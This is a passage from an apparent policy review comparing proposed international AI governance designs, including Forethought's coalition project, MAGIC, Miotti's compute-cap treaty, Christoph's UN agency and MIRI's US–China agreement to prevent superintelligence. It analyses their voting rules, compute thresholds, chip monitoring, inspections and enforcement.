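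Regulated private companies would probably innovate more and spread power more widely than the coalition. But the coalition could hold a monopoly, which would reduce racing, and government involvement might improve security. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but Forethought considers it less feasible and dislikes the concessions to authoritarian states and the risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

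Forethought tentatively concludes that a coalition is the most desirable of the feasible options. Its three main doubts are that the arrangement would be highly unusual, might make slow or poor decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It is more confident that planning such a project in detail is worthwhile, in case a sudden change in political opinion leads governments to create one in a hurry.

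### Votes, switches and divided secrets

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would buy shares and receive profits, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares.

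Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the voting shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The paper presents this arrangement as the central idea, because allies would influence only a few decisions and the United States would run the project from day to day.

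The draft treaty attached to the proposal has a weaker safeguard. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but not the separate agreement of the founders. Companies that buy shares get no vote, so if they bought all of the 23 per cent, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, slightly more than two-thirds. If only those remaining shares counted towards the threshold, it could make every major decision alone.

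Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half the computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. This protects a stored model better than one in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt weights to run them. If American officials seized a data centre while a model was running, the other founders would have to notice and react before anyone copied the weights.

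The United States might refuse to let foreign leaders switch off data centres on its territory. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would be easier for the United States to accept, but the American chips would still be running after the other founders had destroyed theirs.

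### Whether the United States would join

Forethought expects allies to offer money, skilled researchers and secure supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Forethought cites Airbus as a precedent, which European countries created partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. It concedes that many of these threats are far from realistic today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that another country might soon gain overwhelming power.

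By this reasoning, the allies' threats become credible when the United States also has the most to gain from going alone. Forethought replies that the plan requires little of Washington, which would still control most decisions. That makes American membership more likely, but every concession that attracts the United States leaves the other members less able to restrain it.

### Whether a monopoly would end the race

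Supporters of a single laboratory argue that a developer without competitors can be more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and lets the least cautious developer decide the outcome. Companies feel this pressure too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other large AI company were willing. He answered "I think so" and spoke of a long-held hope that scientists would collaborate as AGI approached, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). A moratorium would meet the interviewer's condition by requiring every company to stop, so none would have to trust its competitors to do so voluntarily.

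Pooling could also improve the work. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage compares AI development to a world in which one person constructs each building, without enough time or expertise, because builders are not allowed to work together or refuse to. Brundage is not sure that a CERN for AI is the right plan overall, but thinks it deserves serious consideration.

The two main designs differ in how the laboratory would use its freedom from competition. From the start, MAGIC would build no stronger system until it could prove that the last one was safe. Forethought's project would first speed up to get decisively ahead, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would slow down later, when AI systems could do much of the safety research. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could then be very valuable. If the lead turned out smaller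 than expected, the project would have made AI more dangerous sooner without gaining the time to deal with the danger.

Critics doubt that a monopoly would last, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold over time. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall every two years. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in 2023 would have to drop to 10¹⁹ by 2033 to block the same capability. A single H100 at full speed performs that many operations in less than three hours. Long before then, the ban would cover ordinary laboratories and small firms as well as a few giant data centres.

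That objection makes a permanent monopoly implausible, but supporters can answer that a few years might be enough to learn how to control advanced systems. Forethought proposes only a short-term monopoly. Under its draft treaty, the first arrangement would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The treaty would also let members train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP without approval, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, so it would restrict far fewer projects.

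### Power in one place

Ending the race would leave one organisation with extraordinary power. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* explains how the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone intending it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AGI followed. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might soon control systems that could run most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Other states would then have only the power the board chose to give back. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project.

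A government can seize a company that becomes too powerful, and foreign countries might force a single government to share its technology by threatening war or cutting off chipmaking equipment. Having the main chip suppliers as members makes a coalition's monopoly enforceable, but it would also make the coalition harder for outsiders to pressure in this way. Most of the protection against the coalition's power therefore has to come from disagreement among its members.

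Forethought illustrates that protection with a calculation. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The calculation treats the four as independent, although the same political movement may win elections in several countries. It also counts only leaders whose consent is necessary, and under "Intelsat for AGI" the United States could take most decisions without anyone else's consent. The coalition's protection therefore comes from the short list of major decisions that the United States could not take alone, and from the physical switches. An American project would offer allies less than this, which is Forethought's best reply to anyone who expects that the United States would otherwise build AGI alone.

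### One target for thieves

A laboratory that held the world's most capable models would be a target for spies. LawAI cites a critic, Howard, who argues that centralised control would benefit AI laboratories that are already powerful and malicious actors willing to steal models. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a determined government can keep secrets, and cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This example undercuts their argument, because although the project was kept secret from the public, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a very similar bomb in 1949.

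A better defence is that thieves already have several targets, in companies that must also serve customers and ship products, and guards can protect one isolated site more thoroughly than many commercial ones. But a theft from a monopoly would do more harm. If one of several competing companies loses a model, the others may have something comparable to defend against it. Law-abiding developers outside MAGIC would have nothing comparable to a model stolen from it, because they would have been forbidden to build one.

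### Trusting the exception

MAGIC would do work that its members had made a crime elsewhere, so they would need strong reasons to believe that it was safer than the companies it replaced. Its researchers would want to build more capable systems, as researchers at companies do, and might come to trust their own safety tests too much. Secrecy would keep most outside scientists from checking its work, and no rival laboratory would exist to find mistakes. Miotti wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it, but acknowledges that experts do not yet know how to do this.

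Too much central control could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. That would restore some mutual criticism but leave more sites to guard. As another compromise, Forethought's series suggests restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, and letting companies keep working on helpful ones such as forecasting. The series leaves open whether developers can separate the two in practice.

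Supporters can fairly reply that the public already has to trust a handful of companies, whose directors answer to shareholders and whose laboratories few outsiders can inspect. An international laboratory would at least answer to several governments. This is a good argument for public oversight, but it supports a monopoly only if the oversight works. The MAGIC paper does not specify how that oversight would work. Forethought's plan does, and it gives the United States most of the votes.

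### What each design offers China

MAGIC expresses the hope that the United States and China would champion the project together, and its choice of Singapore reflects this. Miotti named China among the powers that would have to agree to avoid a race, and relied on export controls and sanctions to bring in reluctant states. Neither text explains why Beijing or Washington would trust a laboratory in which the other had influence, or what share of control each would get. Belfield thought that adversaries would find such a project much harder to share than CERN or the International Space Station, and preferred a partnership of American allies. Belfield's comparisons, such as the American Trident missiles on British submarines, come from defence and include no role for China.

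Forethought would like China to join but would not make it a founder, because it assumes that the United States would not accept that. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances that China joins, even though Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. China could buy shares and votes later. If it stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models, it would get access to some of the project's AI, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training them, members would cut it off from all trade related to AI.

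China would thus have to give up an independent frontier industry in favour of a project in which its main rival had a majority. A promise about sovereignty would be hard to enforce against a coalition that had built superintelligence. Forethought itself warns that outsiders who feared such a coalition might steal models, neglect safety or attack data centres. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. A coalition that set out to get decisively ahead would give Beijing a stronger reason to start racing. Rendall and colleagues think monopoly proposals face some of the same obstacles as plans for international control of atomic energy, and that joint safety research might succeed where a monopoly failed. As an early step, they suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international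 forums on AI safety, which would not require either country to stop developing AI.

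## Draft treaties that would cap or halt AI development

A single international laboratory depends on a rule that stops everyone else from building the same AI systems. Several draft treaties contain such a rule, and the later drafts would postpone the laboratory, perhaps for decades.

### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti published in November 2023, proposes a treaty whose members would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were taking precautions such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. Members would also ban AGI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing power was used to build them.

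The ban covers possessing and using a system as well as developing one, and it makes no exception for armed forces or for MAGIC, the joint laboratory that Miotti had proposed a month earlier. Read literally, it would have outlawed products already on sale, such as GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train according to *Summary* (2026), a guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to its own later agreement. A future agency would study very powerful systems and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. The text does not explain how the agency would gather that evidence while the ban applied.

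Developers could also dispute how to count operations. The treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. A company might claim that operations in these formats count for less, or not at all. MIRI's drafts avoid the dispute by counting every operation at least once, whatever its format.

By signing, members would commit only to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, mainly to verify compliance. Until the agency existed, each state would report its own "large concentrations" of advanced chips, which the treaty does not quantify, and raise any suspicions about other states with the UN Security Council. The treaty is more demanding about emergencies, requiring each member to rehearse stopping a training run and withdrawing a model from use. An annual conference in Geneva would review the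 limits as algorithms improved.

The treaty would take effect sixty days after any two states had ratified it, whereas the NPT required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. Requiring only two ratifications lets willing states start early, but the first members would give up frontier AI while every other country continued developing it.

Miotti names three models for the treaty: the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and another 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The treaty repeats the NPT's wording in its promise to negotiate an end to the arms race and in the right to leave if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's "supreme interests". It is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention in banning the same thing for every member, since the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. In an open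 letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, supporters of such a treaty asked for compute thresholds that would fall over time, a joint safety laboratory, a commission to monitor compliance, and shared access to models kept within safe limits. They hoped this access would weaken the incentive to race, whereas Miotti's treaty contains only a general promise to cooperate on sharing benefits.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites both drafts, recommends a conditional treaty instead. Developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight.

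### Christoph's organisation under the UN

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) gives a detailed design for an agency, which Miotti had left to future negotiators a year earlier. The report, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes a treaty body under the UN that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI, coordinate an international research programme and distribute the benefits. The "model treaty text" in the appendix is a prose summary, so diplomats would still have to write the articles.

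Under Christoph's voting rules, each country with advanced AI would start with 100 votes in a general assembly, each country in a middle group with 50, and each of the rest with 25. Countries in the first two groups could earn more. Companies and civil society would share 200. Critical decisions would require two-thirds of the votes, but no "member or coalition" could exercise more than 40 per cent. Since any two-thirds majority is a coalition in the ordinary sense of the word, the rules would block every critical decision unless the treaty defined the term more narrowly.

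The triggers would also cover models that are not AGI, although Christoph presents them as separating AGI from narrow AI. Monitoring would begin at computing systems faster than 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about a thousand H100s, and at training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chatbot model that nobody in these debates treats as AGI, took about 35 times that much computation.

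Christoph sorts violations into three tiers. Late reports would lead to a corrective plan, while failing to report significant computing would bring audits, fines and a suspension of research. Anyone who developed AGI without authorisation could lose access to computing and face criminal prosecution, and the restrictions would end only after 24 months of full compliance. Christoph relies on the Security Council to deal with states that refuse to comply. Company leaders would sit on the executive council that enforces the rules, which would give them a say in cases against their own industry.

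Governments would need five to seven years to set all this up, and full enforcement of the moratorium would not begin until the fifth year. If they had started in 2025, full enforcement on developers would have begun in about 2029.

### The case for prohibition

MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants a halt much sooner. It reasons that training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can yet read a system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that regulators and international standards bodies don't know how to make advanced AI safe either, so a licence from them would not help. MIRI's researchers therefore think the only acceptable policy is to prevent superintelligence until someone solves this problem.

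They add that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a halt, because governments tolerate no comparable risk from nuclear power. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents gave lower estimates, and a reader who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller will find the proposed treaty much harder to justify.

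The halt would have to be global, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the United States could gain about six months by stopping alone before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they might gain a couple of years. The alternative of racing ahead of China leaves perhaps a couple of months to solve every safety problem, according to the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

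By September 2026, bills to ban superintelligent AI had reached legislatures in the United States and Britain, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Two weeks after that report, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot". National bans would bind only the countries that passed them, so a government that had banned superintelligence at home would have an interest in a treaty that also bound its competitors.

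### From a world agency to a council of two

MIRI published its first draft treaty in September 2025 to accompany a book by two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft, on the book's website If Anyone Builds It, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. A Conference of the Parties, in which each member would have one vote, would meet at least once a year to set policy and the budget. A fifteen-seat Executive Council would approve inspections and appoint the agency's head. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat would track chips, check how their owners used them and control research.

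The permanent members would have no veto. Eight of the fifteen members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre against the wishes of both governments, so it is hard to imagine either government signing.

Two months later MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a different arrangement, then a revised version in July 2026. It would have no conference of all members. The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would replace the secretariat. The council could invite other countries to its discussions or admit them as members, but they would have no right to a seat. MIRI's researchers say they start with these two countries because both lead in AI, and because an agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to consent.

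The main changes are as follows.

| Subject | September 2025 draft | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Fifteen states, mostly deciding by majority | The United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing |
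| Training methods in that range | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
| Moving AI chips | The agency must have a chance to watch | The Technical Body must also approve |
| Making AI chips | Monitoring | Monitoring, and possibly a yearly limit on output |
| Restricted AI research | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
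| Amendments | No member may object | The council's members must agree |

If a university in Brazil wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, the September draft would require Brazil to report the run to the agency, and the university could start after a month if it heard nothing. The later agreement would also require Brazil to admit American and Chinese inspectors to the site, and either could refuse permission. Brazil would have no vote in the body that could overrule them. The later agreement is therefore easier for the United States and China to accept than the September draft, but harder for other countries.

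### The training limits

Both texts would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, so developers could not lawfully repeat some training runs they had already completed. MIRI's researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels, because it required its members to scrap ships they already owned.

People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, which Miotti's treaty would not allow. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so a ban on using them would be unworkable. The texts instead limit further training of old models to 10²³ FLOP. The agency or the Technical Body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

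Under both texts, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove intent, and developers would lose an easy defence. But a company that exceeded the limits to make a better translation program could also face the treaty's strongest penalties.

Members would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates how long a cluster of that size would need to reach the limits. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. The calculation assumes that the cluster achieves half its maximum speed, which MIRI's researchers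 call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Because a cluster of exactly sixteen is exempt, the smallest cluster of H100s that a state would have to register has seventeen. It would need a little under 23 months. The same arithmetic for sixteen chips gives these times for all three limits:

| Limit | What happens above it | Time on sixteen H100s |
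|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run and may need approval | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of existing models is illegal | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is illegal without a special exemption | 2 years |

Sixteen chips are therefore poorly suited to training a large new model in secret, but they are enough to break the limit on retraining an old one. Someone with half a million dollars could download an open-weight model small enough for the cluster and retrain it with more than 10²³ FLOP in under eleven weeks, without owning a cluster that the state had to register. Lowering the registration limit to eight chips, which MIRI's researchers mention as a possibility, would only double the time.

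Developers could also try to evade the limit by splitting the work among small clusters. A hundred clusters of sixteen chips, working together without any loss of efficiency, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. This would be illegal, because both texts count chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to discover that a hundred lawful-looking clusters were cooperating.

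### Finding and watching the chips

Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and bring them into declared sites. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers, serial numbers where available, and how they were connected, and update it every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap. Companies could keep their chips, although small clusters might have to move to larger data centres, where their owners would use them remotely.

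MIRI's researchers think that intelligence agencies can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Each government would have to find the small clusters in its own country through sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with technicians. But a government that wanted to hide a project could leave it out of its register, and its rivals would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers to find it.

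New chips would be easier to track because, as Belfield also argued, so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's status complicates this, since China would not accept it as a member state. MIRI's researchers point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT either, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

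Inspectors would then have to check what registered chips were doing. They could measure a data centre's power use, install cameras, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but not train new ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

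Remote checks might eventually replace many of these visits. MIRI's researchers estimate that chips secure enough to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and longer to produce or fit to old hardware. In its first years, the agreement would therefore require inspectors inside data centres, including some that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. It allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would make it more acceptable but leave monitoring weakest where a government is most likely to hide something.

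### Restrictions on research

Any cap on computing weakens as algorithms improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues reported. At that rate, a system that takes sixteen H100s two years to train would take them nine days four years later.

Both texts therefore restrict research as well as training. A division with representatives from every member would class restricted work as either controlled or banned. Controlled work could continue if the division could review it. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned work. The restrictions would cover research into more efficient training methods, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still apply AI to problems such as drug discovery if they did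 not make general-purpose systems more capable.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its reasons for restricting it anyway include the steady fall in computing needs and two other dangers. The first is a sudden advance like the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. The second is a method unlike today's that needs far fewer chips, which could make the system of registers useless.

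This is a strong argument that a long-lasting cap on computing needs some control of research, but it doesn't show that the control would work. MIRI's researchers put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge, and this kind of research would do the most damage to the agreement.

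It would also be hard to separate restricted research from permitted research, since a method that trains a medical model with half the data might do the same for a general-purpose one. The September draft would have restricted any improvement in the methods behind frontier models. The later text is narrower, but it leaves officials to decide what would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent in American law. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

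Both texts try to deter secret work by protecting informants. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent anyone from reporting a violation. An engineer in a closed country would still have to get a message out, and perhaps leave, before the authorities noticed.

### Inspections, sanctions and force

Under the September draft, a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and guards could search anyone who left the site in the meantime. The country could object to individual inspectors but not to the visit, and would have to accept up to twenty visits a year.

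The US–China agreement keeps challenge inspections but makes them subject to the council's consensus. Taken literally, this would let either country block inspections on its own territory and prevent the council from finding it in violation. Other members would have no such protection. The United States and China would each rely on their own intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance, and the agreement forbids either to obstruct the other's agencies. Earlier arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow also relied on each side's satellites, but missile silos are easier to see from above than the work inside a data centre.

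A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what both texts call Protective Actions. The September draft from If Anyone Builds It lists these as cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort except in emergencies. A state that took such action would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and why, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not occupy territory or change a government.

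Any member could take these actions against members or outsiders if it judged that it had "credible evidence", and the council would review them only afterwards. In the later agreement, a review of an American or Chinese strike would again require the attacker's consent. Under the September draft, members would also promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression or to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not have made that promise. The draft bases these powers partly on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits a state to strike first.

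MIRI defends the provision by arguing that frightened states might use force even without a treaty, and that a treaty can give them other options to try first. This argument is plausible when the parties share the same evidence. But secret research on a few ordinary computers is hard to confirm from abroad, so a state could go to war over a mistaken suspicion.

A state could not escape these powers by withdrawing, so the right to withdraw would be of little use to a country with a large AI industry. A withdrawing state would have to give a year's notice and, under the September draft, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during that year. Other members could still act against it later if they had evidence that it was building superintelligence.

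### How long a halt would last

Neither text has an end date. MIRI's researchers suggest that states might lift the restrictions once scientists had spent years solving problems in controlling AI and agreed that their methods worked. States might also require stronger protection against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project.

One objection is that a shorter pause might be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argues that because nobody knows how hard the problem is, states should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if they can. The voting rule would make the halt harder to shorten. Both the United States and China would have to agree to raise the limits, so either could prolong the halt after the other had concluded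 that it was safe to go on.

Other proposals, such as Forethought's plan for an international project, would use AI to speed up safety research. MIRI's researchers doubt that the first systems able to help would be both capable enough to solve the safety problem quickly and trustworthy enough to rely on. Their doubt is reasonable, but the research restrictions they propose would prevent anyone from building a more capable assistant to test it.

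Another objection is that governments would gain too much power, since they would track researchers, monitor data centres and decide which ideas people may publish. Supporters reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This assumes that someone will soon build one and be able to control it. If superintelligence is decades away, surveillance would do certain harm to prevent a speculative concentration of power. MIRI's researchers suggest limited powers and openness as safeguards, but each member country's own agency would do most of the monitoring at home, and some members would be dictatorships.

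A long halt would also give cheats more time. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They considered destroying all AI chips, which might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, even though this would mean much less warning if someone cheated.

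### Technical progress and political will

The July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Its limits apply only to training, so if an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought that models were not yet that capable. Every design that relies on training compute raises the question of whether it is still a good measure of danger.

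The other warning is that the political will does not exist. As of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. Having a treaty already drafted would save time if that happened, but two rivals in a crisis might still not trust each other enough to sign it.

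MIRI proposes reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would open a secure channel between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test verification methods together only after these steps. The early steps could be useful even to governments that do not expect superintelligence soon. Until the joint tests, however, each country would have to trust the other's disclosures or check them through its own intelligence services.

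## How the designs compare in mandate, trigger and power

MIRI's proposed US–China agreement could lead to a military strike on a data centre, whereas the organisation that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018 would have hosted discussions and drafted standards. The table compares these two designs and ten others on five questions.

| Design | Whom it would govern | Mandate | Trigger | Enforcement | Reason to join |
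|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) | States | Host talks, draft standards | None | None at first | Compatible national rules |
| Chesterman (2021) | States | Uphold three red lines, share reports of incidents | AI that crosses a red line | UN Security Council, in extreme cases | Shared AI technology |
| Marcus and Reuel (April 2023) | Unclear | Give advice, build auditing tools | None | None specified | Fewer conflicting rules |
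| OpenAI (May 2023) | Developers | Inspect, audit, restrict deployment | Compute or capability, with no figure | Inspections, with no stated penalty | None stated |
| Ho and colleagues (July 2023) | States | Set standards, perhaps monitor | Advanced AI that poses global risks | From self-reporting to inspections | Computing power or AI systems |
| Trager and colleagues (August 2023) | States | Certify national regulation | 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 chips | Trade bans | Access to markets |
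| Hausenloy and colleagues (October 2023) | States and developers | Build the most advanced AI | 10²⁴ FLOP | Cloud companies refuse larger runs; export controls | A share of the results |
| Miotti's treaty (November 2023) | States | Ban AI above a cap; negotiate an agency | 10²¹ FLOP for regulation, 10²⁴ for the ban | Each government, with reports to the Security Council | A general promise of benefits |
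| Belfield (2024) | States, companies, data centres | Monitor national rules, perhaps inspect | 10²⁶ FLOP | Refusal to sell chips | Access to chips |
| Christoph (2024) | States and developers | Enforce a moratorium on AGI | About 8.6 × 10²² FLOP | Fines, loss of computing, Security Council | A share of the benefits |
| MIRI's US–China agreement (2025, revised 2026) | States and owners of chips | Prevent superintelligence | More than 16 H100s; 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspections, sanctions, force | Rivals stop too; access to chips |
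| Forethought (2026) | Members and rival projects | Build AGI for a coalition | 10²⁷ FLOP | An end to AI trade with rivals | Profits and votes |

Four of the designs set a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager and colleagues would require a licence for training runs above it, while the other three would ban them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* found that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than domestic law. The European Union's AI Act singles out models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order of 2023 required reports above 10²⁶. A government that signed one of the stricter treaties would have to control models that its own laws do not cover.

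The review also describes proposals that set a limit even for a joint laboratory. Under Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, only the laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would reserve work above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint laboratory and prohibit work with "unacceptable" risk until better safeguards exist. MAGIC has no fixed limit, so the people running it would have to judge when to stop.

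Designs also differ in what happens if a regulator does nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for one, but under MIRI's draft of September 2025, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could usually start after 30 days without a response. This difference matters because current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged. Miotti wants developers to prove that their systems are safe, which for now would amount to a ban. The researcher Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a system is dangerous, and recommends tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Under that assumption, most projects would go ahead until someone develops such tests.

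The 2023 designs with the clearest numerical limits, MAGIC and Miotti's treaty, cap compute but have no voting rules to determine who would be in charge. Later designs from Christoph, MIRI and Forethought include both a cap and voting rules, which makes them easier to criticise but also to negotiate over.

Few designs explain how the restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most covered withdrawal by a single state instead. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. This would give governments a date to plan around, but companies could use the time to prepare for a rush of development when the period ended.

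### A scale of ambition

A six-step scale shows how the designs' powers compare by date. At the lowest step, a body can only advise. The next four steps let it set standards, audit states, inspect firms and forbid projects, in that order. At the highest step, it builds AI that nobody else may build. Each design below is placed at the highest step that its international rules would reach for a frontier AI project.

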